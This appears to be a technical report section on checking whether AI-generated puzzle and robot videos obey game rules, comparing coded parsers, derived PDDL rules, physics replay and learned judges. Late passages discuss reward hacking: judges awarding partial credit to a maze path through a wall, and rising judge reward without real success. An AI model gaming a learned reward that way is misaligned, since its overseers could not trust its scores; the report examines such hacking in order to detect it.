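Sokoban has the same rules whether the box is a yellow square or a photographed wooden crate, but a template cut from the yellow square won't match the crate. Only the parser fails here. Zhang and colleagues reviewed other companies' videos by hand for this reason.

Dividing the picture into equal squares is also accurate only when the camera is directly above the board. If the camera is tilted, distant cells look smaller, and the parser's evenly spaced lines cut across them. If the board is flat, a program can correct this by finding the four corners and stretching the picture back into a rectangle.

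That correction doesn't work for stacked blocks. In a true isometric view, the camera looks along a diagonal of the cubes, so a ball at (1,1,1) and a ball at (2,2,2) appear at the same spot in the picture. The parser has to work out which cell the ball is in from its earlier position or from the blocks that hide it. Jun and colleagues draw their 3D mazes from an isometric angle, which may be part of the reason their tracker has more trouble with those mazes.

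Segmentation, one of the remedies that Xu and colleagues suggest, divides a picture into regions that belong to separate objects. Contour detection traces their outlines. Either could find the wooden crate without a stored template, but a program would still have to identify the region as a box and work out that it stands at (2,3). That requires a list of possible objects and a map of the board, which is much of what the programmer already had to supply. A neural model that reads the whole board could replace more of the parser, but its errors would be harder to trace.

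Researchers can also avoid the problem by controlling the scene. Zhang and colleagues film all their robot tasks with a fixed camera above a clean table, so their results don't show how well the checker would work with a cluttered table or a moving camera.

### A kitchen whose rules nobody has listed

Even if a parser correctly names and locates every object in every frame of a video, the checker still needs rules for which changes to allow, and nobody has a complete list of them. In a video of someone making tea, for example, steam can appear from nowhere and a teabag can disappear under the water, but a spoon can't disappear in mid-air.

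A grid-world checker can treat any change that no legal move explains as illegal. The same policy would falsely reject a kitchen video when steam rose from the kettle if the rules didn't cover steam. A checker that instead accepted anything no rule forbids would miss every mistake the programmer forgot to forbid. A better parser would not prevent either error, because both come from incomplete rules.

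The method can be applied to cooking if the rules fit in a program. *Simulation to Rules* includes the cooking game Overcooked among its six grid worlds, and that game's rules fit in a program because its designers chose them.

Writing the rules takes less work if a coding agent does the programming, as it did for Zhang and colleagues. They adapted the idea from earlier work in which language models write reward functions as code. The agent still needs a few general rules for each task and a set of correct videos.

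Both were available for the robot tasks because the tasks are small puzzles in realistic pictures. In the tasks' version of Tower of Hanoi, three blocks of different sizes stand on three pads, and no block may rest on a smaller one. Each block can be on any pad, and the size rule fixes the order within each stack, so there are only 3³ = 27 legal arrangements. The agent can move only the top block of a stack, and no block may move unless a gripper holds it.

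Someone could film a hundred correct attempts at making tea and ask an agent to write a checker that accepts them all. But if nobody in the videos pours water into the toaster, a checker with no rule against doing so will still accept every video.

### Rules derived from a picture and a description

*Simulation to Rules* goes further towards writing the rules automatically. It uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. A *domain file* contains the rules, written as the conditions and effects of each action. A *problem file* lists the objects, their starting positions and the goal. Given both files, existing planning software can search for a solution.

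The system, called VLMFP, writes both files from a picture of the board and a description of the game in words. The description already states the rules, such as that the player may not step onto a hole, so the system translates rules more than it discovers them. It divides the work between two vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. SimVLM is a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 430,000 examples from the six grid worlds to describe boards and predict the results of moves. GPT-4o writes the files. They work in a loop:

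1. SimVLM describes the board in words, and GPT-4o uses the description and the picture to write both files.
2. The system checks that the files are valid and agree with each other. If the problem file mentions ice holes but the domain file doesn't define them, GPT-4o has to try again.
3. The system samples random sequences of moves that the files allow and asks SimVLM whether each is possible. It also samples sequences that SimVLM considers possible and tests them against the files.
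4. GPT-4o revises the files where the two disagree. The loop ends when they agree and the planner finds a solution.

Let a be the share of SimVLM's sequences that the files allow, and b the share of the files' sequences that SimVLM considers possible, each averaged over sequences of different lengths. The agreement score is their harmonic mean:

```
score = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)
```

On the first FrozenLake board in this report, the elf starts at (3,3) with a hole directly above it, so its only legal first move is to the left. Suppose GPT-4o omits the rule about holes. The files it writes then allow moves both left and up. For sequences of one move, a is 1, because the files allow everything SimVLM allows, but b is 1/2, because SimVLM rejects the move up. The score falls to 2/3.

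If a checker is missing a rule, it can accept illegal transitions. Running it on correct videos won't reveal this, because that only tests whether it accepts what it should. For a game with an exact simulator, a coding agent could also look for missing rules by generating transitions that its checker accepts and using the simulator to check whether they are legal.

*Simulation to Rules* reports how often the resulting plans solved new puzzles. The alternative in the table is the strongest method in the comparison, which also uses GPT-4o:

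| Puzzles | Drawing styles seen in training | New drawing styles |
|---|---|---|
| Six grid worlds, VLMFP | 70.0% | 54.1% |
| Six grid worlds, best alternative | 30.7% | 32.3% |
| Two 3D robot tasks, VLMFP | 86.4% | 79.8% |

These figures don't measure how often the derived rules were right. A correct domain file can fail because the problem file puts a hole in the wrong cell, and a wrong domain file can succeed. For example, without the rule about holes, the FrozenLake board appears to have two shortest solutions, left then up and up then left. If the planner returns the first, the plan works and counts as a success. But a checker has to judge every transition that a model might draw, not just one route, and a checker built from the same file would accept every step into a hole.

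The fall in planning success from 70.0 to 54.1 per cent also shows that this score depends on both reading the pictures and getting the rules right. A new drawing style doesn't change a game's rules, so most of those 16 points were probably lost in reading the pictures. SimVLM's average accuracy at describing boards and simulating moves fell only from 87.3 to 86.0 per cent, so it isn't the obvious cause. GPT-4o also looks at the picture when it writes the files, and its misreadings could account for some of the fall.

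A more direct measure is that about 93 per cent of Chen and colleagues' validators were correct as first written. But each validator covered one extra rule for a small maze, which is easier to write than a whole game.

SimVLM's errors can also spoil correct files, because when it wrongly labels a move as impossible, the loop prompts GPT-4o to change a rule that was right. SimVLM was trained on 430,000 simulated sequences of moves, which presumably came from programs that already contained the rules. Nobody has such a program for an ordinary kitchen, so this training method could not be used there.

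### A tidy room

The method's measure of progress fails when the goal has no agreed definition. Xu and colleagues mention designing a room's layout as a task that suits pictures better than words. A parser might identify every object in the room, and the rules might correctly classify every move as legal or illegal, but no program can count the moves left to a tidy room until someone defines "tidy". Two people who share the room may disagree about whether books belong on the desk.

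Counting misplaced objects would have the same weakness as measuring the distance between a Sokoban box and its target, because both measures can get worse on the way to a solution. For example, someone who empties a cupboard to reorganise it raises the count before lowering it.

In Zhang and colleagues' Blocks World tasks, the robot has to arrange blocks to match a small model at the front of the table, and a program can compare the result with the model. A photograph of the finished room would make the goal of tidying it just as exact, but the checker would then reject every other tidy arrangement.

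Xu and colleagues suggest judging steps by final success instead. A program would let the model continue many times from a given picture and count how often it reached the goal. If 5 of 20 continuations succeeded before a step and 10 of 20 after it, the step probably helped. This method needs no distance map, but judging that one step would take 40 generated videos, and the result would be noisy. With a true success rate of 50 per cent, the share of successes in a sample of 20 typically varies by about 11 percentage points, so a small improvement could not be distinguished from chance.

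They add that this approach would remove the need for a dynamics interpreter. That is plausible if the continuations run in a simulator, which prevents illegal moves, but much less plausible if they are the model's own videos. Nearly half of Zhang and colleagues' jointly generated Sokoban videos ended on a solved board after breaking a rule, and a reward based only on final success would have reinforced all of them. For the tidy room, someone also has to judge the last picture, so the disagreement about the books remains.

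### Motion without separate moves

The rules are written for completed moves, so the method assumes that each action has a clear end. A Sokoban push ends when the box reaches the next cell, but stirring a pan has no comparable endpoint. A parser could locate the spoon in every frame, but without a way to choose which frames to compare, it would produce a list of positions instead of the sequence of states the rules need.

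Robot tasks offer a partial solution because an arm often stops or changes its grip. Zhang and colleagues compare *rest states*, in which the blocks have stopped moving. One pick-and-place takes about 25 frames, so the checker treats those frames as a single move but still tests that no block slides without a gripper. Jun and colleagues use the opening and closing of the gripper as landmarks. Both methods suit tasks made of separate grasps, but neither would divide up wiping a table, where the hand may hold the same cloth and keep moving throughout.

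Another option is to check the path instead of the moves. In Jun and colleagues' navigation task, a learned model predicts where the camera should travel, and their program compares the path in the generated video with the prediction at nine points. The basic tolerance is 15 centimetres at the ends of the path, rising to 50 centimetres near the middle. The program treats the first point outside the tolerance as the failure. This handles smooth motion, but it again relies on a single reference solution, so a video that goes round the other side of an obstacle could fail even if that route is just as good.

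### Replaying a plan in a physics simulator

A physics simulator can relax several of the assumptions at once. It keeps track of objects that the camera can't see, it computes the effects of movements without a list of legal moves, and it has no need to divide motion into steps. Jun and colleagues use one to check robot plans as follows:

1. A video model generates a clip of a two-armed robot doing the task.
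2. A second neural network, called an *inverse dynamics model*, infers the robot's movements from the clip and writes them as a sequence of commands with 14 numbers each.
3. The RoboTwin simulator carries out the commands.
4. The simulator's own success test for the task decides whether the robot succeeded.

If the robot grasps an object, moves it towards the goal and releases it in the wrong place, the search keeps the video up to the point where the gripper last opened before that release. The model then generates a new ending. This preserves the robot's approach to the object, which may have taken several seconds of video.

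The simulator tests the movements inferred from a video, not its images, so a video containing an impossible image can pass if those movements work. The success test also covers only the conditions its author included. One of the ten tasks is to put bread in a skillet. A test that checked only where the bread ended up would not supply the missing kitchen rules, and would pass a robot that knocked over a cup on the way.

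Jun and colleagues ran ten episodes of each task in clean scenes and ten in randomised scenes, which have unfamiliar backgrounds and object positions. The table shows how many of the 100 episodes in each condition succeeded:

| Scenes | Videos per episode | Independent resampling | Temporal Backtracking Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 46 | 50 |
| Clean | 5 | 49 | 53 |
| Randomised | 3 | 15 | 16 |
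| Randomised | 5 | 17 | 18 |

The search adds four successes in clean scenes and one in randomised scenes. Jun and colleagues attribute the difference to the video model, which rarely gets the robot to the object in unfamiliar scenes and so leaves few good beginnings to reuse. The resampling results support part of this explanation. Resampling doesn't depend on choosing a good restart point, yet its successes with three videos per episode fell from 46 to 15.

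The success test is an unlikely cause, because it reads the true positions of objects from the simulator, so a strange background can't affect it. The inverse dynamics model could be the cause, because it has to interpret the generated frames, background included, and Jun and colleagues don't test it separately. If it misread a correct video, the simulator would carry out the wrong movements and record a failure, just as if the video had been wrong. In grid-world terms, this would be a parser error leading to a false reject.

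A simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could record successful robot episodes in the randomised scenes, pass those videos through the inverse dynamics model, and replay the resulting movements. If most replays succeeded, the video model would be the main cause of the fall. If many failed, the conversion from video to movement would also be a cause.

The fall in the search's gain over resampling, from four points to one, could easily be chance, although the collapse in overall success is far too large to be. Even if the search had solved the same 46 clean episodes as resampling plus four others, two equally good methods would produce a four-to-none split by chance one time in eight. The ten tasks also favour the search, since Jun and colleagues chose them for having partial progress that it could reuse.

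## Learned readers and judges

A neural network can serve as a reader or a judge in a checker. A *learned reader* replaces the state parser. It turns a picture into a symbolic state, and coded rules then test the transitions. A *learned judge* replaces the rules too and returns a verdict, sometimes with an explanation. SimVLM, the model from *Simulation to Rules*, does both jobs, since it describes a board in words and predicts whether a move on that board is possible.

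The difference between a reader and a judge matters most when a verdict is wrong. A person can compare the reader's list of positions with the picture, but a judge provides only its answer and any reason it gave.

### A learned reader for robot videos

Zhang and colleagues use a learned reader for their RoboTwin-Plan tasks, where a robot arm can pass in front of the blocks it is rearranging. The reader has three stages:

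1. DINOv3, an image encoder that Meta trained on unlabelled pictures, converts each frame into numerical features. Zhang and colleagues keep it frozen, which means that their own training doesn't change it.
2. A transformer decoder, which they train, uses the features to predict the position of every block and whether each gripper holds it.
3. A Viterbi decoder turns the predictions for all the frames into a sequence of arrangements.

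The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence as a whole, so a doubtful frame can borrow evidence from its neighbours. In its standard form, it computes the score of the best sequence that ends in arrangement s at frame t:

```
best(t, s) = log P(frame t | s)
             + max over s′ of [ best(t − 1, s′) + log P(s | s′) ]
```

P(frame t | s) measures how well the predictions for frame t fit arrangement s, and P(s | s′) is the probability that s comes one frame after s′. After the last frame, the program takes the arrangement with the highest score and traces the sequence back from there.

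Suppose a block sits on the left pad and, under the model, has a 1 per cent chance of changing pads between two frames. In one smudged frame, the predictions give the right pad a probability of 60 per cent and the left pad 40 per cent. Reading that frame as "right" multiplies the sequence's probability by 1.5, but the block would then have to move to the right pad and back, which divides the probability by about 9,800. The algorithm therefore keeps the block on the left.

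The same smoothing can hide a real fault. If the generated block does jump to the right pad, and the predictions favour the right pad by 98 to 2, each frame contributes a factor of 49 in favour of the jump. Two such frames give a factor of about 2,400, which isn't enough to outweigh the smoothing, so the jump appears in the sequence only if it lasts at least three frames.

The result also depends on which arrangements the algorithm considers. Three blocks of different sizes can stand on three pads in 60 ways, and the rules of Tower of Hanoi allow 27 of them. If the algorithm considered only those 27, it would misread a large block on a small one as a legal stack, and the coded rules would have nothing to reject. Zhang and colleagues apply the size rule after this stage, so the algorithm can presumably return illegal stacks, but they don't publish its candidate arrangements or its probabilities.

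Their checker also includes a small learned classifier that uses DINOv3's features for each patch of the frame to flag visual defects in the arm or the blocks. After corrective fine-tuning, visual defects accounted for more than half of the failed robot videos, so most of the recorded failures relied on this classifier rather than on coded rules. Zhang and colleagues give no separate error rate for the classifier.

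#### Where the training data comes from

The simulator records where every block is in each frame of the training videos, and the decoder learns from this record, so nobody has to label the frames by hand. The median episode lengths imply that the 10,000 training episodes contain about 1.1 million frames. Without a simulator, labeling that many by hand at ten seconds per frame would take about 3,000 hours. Fewer frames might be enough, but the decoder would still need new labels for each new kind of object.

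A reader trained this way can also fail on generated frames, even of the same table. Zhang and colleagues kept only episodes in which the robot followed a legal plan to the goal, so the decoder probably never saw a large block on a small one or a block that had vanished. Those are the frames where correct readings matter most, and the decoder's good accuracy on expert videos, described earlier, doesn't show whether it can read them. A simulator could easily supply training images of the first kind by placing blocks illegally and rendering the result.

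### Asking a model whether a maze is solved

*Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different group from *ViDecide*'s) introduces ViVerBench, a test for judges with 3,594 true-or-false questions in 16 categories. In two categories, the judge must decide whether a maze path or a FrozenLake sequence is valid. Scripts generated both categories, so a judge's accuracy on them measures how often it agrees with exact rules.

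The test has two scores. The first counts correct verdicts. The second also requires a correct reason whenever the judge correctly rejects an example, and GPT-4.1 compares that reason with the stored one. The table gives both, in per cent:

| Judge | Maze: verdict | Maze: verdict and reason | FrozenLake: verdict | FrozenLake: verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7 | | 100 | |
| OpenAI o1 | 58.7 | 53.7 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
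| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.0 | 53.3 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5 | 50.7 | 31.7 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.7 | 45.3 | 40.4 | 40.4 |
| OmniVerifier-7B | 56.3 | 49.7 | 48.2 | 40.7 |

Random guessing would get 50 per cent of verdicts right. Each category has about 225 questions on average, which means chance can move a score by six or seven points either way, so none of the models is far above guessing on mazes. The large models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

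GPT-5's two maze scores differ by 19 points. If half of the mazes were invalid, as in the benchmark overall, GPT-5 rejected 38 per cent of the invalid ones for the wrong reason. Its explanations in those cases would mislead anyone using them to find the fault.

Accuracy this low would make a judge nearly useless for comparing models, because its errors shrink the measured gap between them. If a judge was right 58.7 per cent of the time on a balanced test, with the same error rates for both models, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 1.7 points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.4 per cent accuracy on FrozenLake, the gap would appear as 6.1 points.

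*MMGR* uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge its maze videos. This task may be easier than ViVerBench, because the model is also given the correct solution and answers narrower questions. Its score of 58.0 per cent on ViVerBench is still a good reason to check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained their own judge, OmniVerifier-7B, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning on 28,000 examples, mostly rewarding it for a correct verdict. They made false examples by taking detailed pictures with accurate descriptions and either changing a detail in the description or repainting an object in the picture. Training raised accuracy across the whole benchmark from 57.0 to 65.3 per cent. But the training pictures included no mazes, and its accuracy stayed close to chance on both grid tasks.

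A judge trained only on mazes also improved little on anything else. The researchers recommend separate training data for each reasoning task, which makes a general judge much less convenient.

### Splitting the verdict into questions

A single verdict doesn't show which requirement a picture failed. In *OmniVerifier-C1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a judge to split a prompt or a set of rules into yes-or-no questions, answer each one, and report the share of requirements the picture meets. A picture that meets five of seven scores 0.71.

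The judge is based on Qwen3-VL-8B. Liu and colleagues first trained it to imitate how a larger model, Seed1.8, splits prompts, and then used reinforcement learning on pictures from three image generators. A picture with K questions provides K + 1 exercises, one for each answer and one for the overall score. The reward for the overall score is 1 minus its distance from the true score.

On 200 held-out questions, the judge agreed with human labels 94.0 per cent of the time, compared with 67.0 per cent before training. It did not improve similarly on the grid tasks in ViVerBench. Its accuracy on mazes rose from 42.0 to 46.6 per cent, which is still no better than guessing, and its accuracy on FrozenLake fell from 69.3 to 67.9 per cent. The training prompts described ordinary scenes, so again the skill probably didn't transfer to grids.

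The choice of questions can also distort the score. For the prompt "A red apple is placed on a table", the judge sometimes generated questions about whether the apple was a fruit and whether it was round. Any apple passes both, so they raise the score of a picture with the apple in the wrong place. The overall score was off by 0.039 on average when Liu and colleagues asked for 11 to 20 questions, and by 0.072 when they asked for 21 to 30.

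*RULER-Bench* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) has 622 prompts for video models, including a category of games, and about 6,500 questions for judging the videos, which GPT-5 drafted and people checked. For each question, OpenAI's o3 rates the video as good, medium or bad, which count as 100, 50 and 0. The questions cover instruction following, visual consistency, visual fidelity and rule coherence, and the overall score is the plain average of the four.

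This average is a poor measure of rule-following. Sora 2 has the highest overall score on games, at 54.9, but its rule coherence is only 20.0. Its average comes mainly from visual fidelity, at 88.2, and visual consistency, at 72.3. Rule coherence also gives partial credit, so the 20.0 isn't a success rate.

To test o3, people answered 813 of the questions for 80 videos. o3 agreed with them 85.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.0 per cent for GPT-5 and 72.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the 85.1 per cent figure combines all six categories of prompt, and o3 may be much less reliable on games. On ViVerBench, it judged 51.7 per cent of mazes and 67.1 per cent of FrozenLake sequences correctly.

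### A model that filters its own pictures

A *unified* model both generates images and answers questions about them, so it can judge its own images. *Planning with Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) uses this ability to filter the model's predicted images during planning. This needs no second model or coded rules, but it works only if the model can detect errors in the images it generates.

A model can catch some of its own drawing mistakes by checking the image again. For example, it might draw a player on the wrong side of a wall even though it answers correctly that players can't walk through walls. But a second check may miss a mistake that comes from a wrong rule. If the model has learned that Sokoban players can pull boxes, it may draw a pull and then approve it for the same reason.

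Suppose a model predicts 100 boards, of which 20 are illegal, and the judge accepts all 80 legal ones. A judge whose errors are unrelated to the model's, and which misses one illegal board in ten, would accept two of the 20, so about 2 per cent of the accepted boards would be illegal. Now suppose the model judges its own boards, and half of the illegal ones come from a wrong rule. It would accept those ten however many times it was asked, and perhaps one of the others, so about 12 per cent of the accepted boards would be illegal.

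Iyengar found that language-model judges often accept the same wrong answers, which suggests that even a separate judge may share some errors. In a loosely related test with ordinary pictures, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had a judge find faults in a generated picture and ask the generator to fix them. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge, scores on a test of reasoning in images rose by 1.9 points for Qwen-Image, which comes from the same family of models, and by 1.0 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. If the judge tended to miss faults in pictures from its own family, one would expect Qwen-Image to gain less. But the judge and Qwen-Image are separate models, and GPT-Image-1 started from a much higher score, so the comparison is weak evidence about a model that judges itself.

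Grid worlds allow a direct test of whether a unified model makes the same errors when generating boards as when judging them. Researchers could collect illegal boards from two such models, confirm with a coded checker that they are illegal, and have each model judge both sets. If each model accepted more of its own illegal boards than the other model did, that would be evidence of shared errors.

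### Training against a learned judge

Liu and colleagues also used their judge as a reward for an image model, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509. The model receives a puzzle and draws the finished solution in one picture, so there are no intermediate boards to check. The six kinds of puzzle include mazes and 4×4 Sudoku.

They argue that a graded reward gives training more to work with than a pass or fail. Let q_k be the probability that a picture satisfies exactly k of its K questions. Among pairs of pictures that satisfy different numbers of questions, a pass-or-fail reward puts the better one ahead in this share of cases:

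```
2·q_K·(1 − q_K) / (1 − Σ q_k²)
```

If there are four questions, and 10 per cent of pictures satisfy all four, 30 per cent satisfy three, 30 per cent satisfy two and 30 per cent satisfy one, then two randomly chosen pictures satisfy different numbers of questions with probability 0.72. An all-or-nothing reward can order such a pair only when one of the pictures satisfies all four, which has probability 0.18, so it orders a quarter of these pairs. A graded reward, which rises with the number of questions satisfied, orders all of them correctly.

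The proof assumes that the judge answers every question correctly and that satisfying more questions makes a picture better. The second assumption is doubtful for puzzles. Suppose the judge answers four questions about a maze: whether the path begins at the start, ends at the goal, avoids the walls and leaves the maze unchanged. A path that cuts through a wall to reach the goal scores 3/4, and so does a legal path that stops halfway. Breaking a rule loses only part of the score, as with Zhu and colleagues' Sokoban reward.

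Liu and colleagues compared two versions of the judge. One sees the puzzle, the rules and the generated picture, and has to work out the solution itself. The other also sees a picture of the correct answer. Their worked examples show why this helps. The task is to draw the front view of a stack of cubes on a 3×3 grid, and both examples appear to use the same drawing:

```
correct answer     model's drawing     answer the first judge worked out
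.  X  X            .  X  X             .  X  X
.  X  X            .  X  X             X  X  X
X  X  X            X  X  .             X  X  X
```

The drawing has one wrong cell, at the bottom right. The judge with the answer finds it and gives 8/9. The judge without the answer wrongly fills the middle cell on the left in its own solution, so it marks a correct cell as wrong and gives 7/9.

The difference also appears in the trained models' scores:

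| Training of the image model | Maze | Maze, hard | Sudoku | Sudoku, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 8.7 | 22.2 | 5.6 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions | 56.8 | 19.0 | 63.6 | 30.0 |
| Then reinforcement learning, judge without the answer | 67.8 | 34.8 | 77.7 | 50.7 |
| Then reinforcement learning, judge with the answer | 85.3 | 51.9 | 90.0 | 63.0 |

Both judges appear to help, and the gains on the hard puzzles are especially encouraging because Liu and colleagues kept those puzzles out of training. But they don't explain exactly how they calculated these scores. To track progress during training, they used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge and showed it the correct answer. If the final scores were calculated the same way, one learned judge was grading a model trained to score well with another, and the model trained with the answer picture was tested in almost the same way as it was trained.

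The maze result is also surprising. If the judge that isn't given the answer is the one that scored 46.6 per cent on ViVerBench's mazes, it is hard to see how its rewards could teach a model to solve mazes. It may give useful scores for simpler features, such as whether the walls are intact or the path reaches the goal. The evaluator may also give credit for those features, so some of the gain may come from better drawing rather than better maze solving.

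A coded checker could settle this for Sudoku by reading the 16 digits, confirming that the given ones haven't changed, and testing the rows, columns and 2×2 blocks. Plotting the success rate it measures beside the judge's reward during training would also reveal reward hacking, because the reward would keep rising after the success rate stopped rising. Liu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

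The judge that is given the correct answer is useful in fewer cases than its scores suggest. Liu and colleagues limit these tests to puzzles with one correct picture and leave problems with several answers to future work. On a FrozenLake board with two shortest routes, a judge that compared each drawing with one stored route could penalise a drawing of the other, as F1 does. When only one picture is correct, a program that can read the cells can make the same comparison exactly.

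### What a person can inspect

When a coded checker rejects a maze video, it can report, for example, that the player moved from (3,2) to (3,3) between frames 30 and 31 and that a wall separates those cells. Anyone can look at the two frames and see whether the parser misread them or the stored map is wrong. A programmer can then fix the error for all later videos.

A learned reader produces the same kind of report. A person can still see that it put the player in the wrong cell, but finding out why is harder, and the usual remedy is more training data. Smoothing across frames makes the cause harder still to find, because the reported arrangement may differ from the one predicted for that frame alone. Saving both arrangements would show whether the error came from the prediction or the smoothing.

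A person can read a judge's explanation but can't assume that it accounts for the verdict. GPT-5, for example, gave wrong reasons for rejecting mazes. Asking the judge about each rule separately narrows the search for the error. If the judge answers "no" when asked whether the path avoids the walls, a person knows which rule to check, but not which wall to look at.

A judge's main advantage is that it can assess images no parser was written for, such as a photorealistic Sokoban crate. RULER-Bench covers 40 tasks with one judge, while Zhang and colleagues needed a separate program for each of theirs. But people still had to check RULER-Bench's questions, and He and colleagues wrote the explanations of the correct outcome for the games by hand because language models often got the strategy wrong.

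For a grid world with known rules, coded rules score much higher on accuracy. If the drawings vary too much for a coded parser, a learned reader is the safer replacement, because the rules stay exact and people can still inspect each reading. A judge makes more sense for features that are hard to code, such as a distorted robot arm.

A judge could also speed up the search for a coded checker's false rejects. Zhang and colleagues did this search by hand for models that hadn't learned their drawing style. The judge could sort the rejected videos so that people first reviewed those it labeled correct. Its mistakes would then waste some reviewing time or leave a few false rejects unnoticed, but they wouldn't add false accepts to the score.
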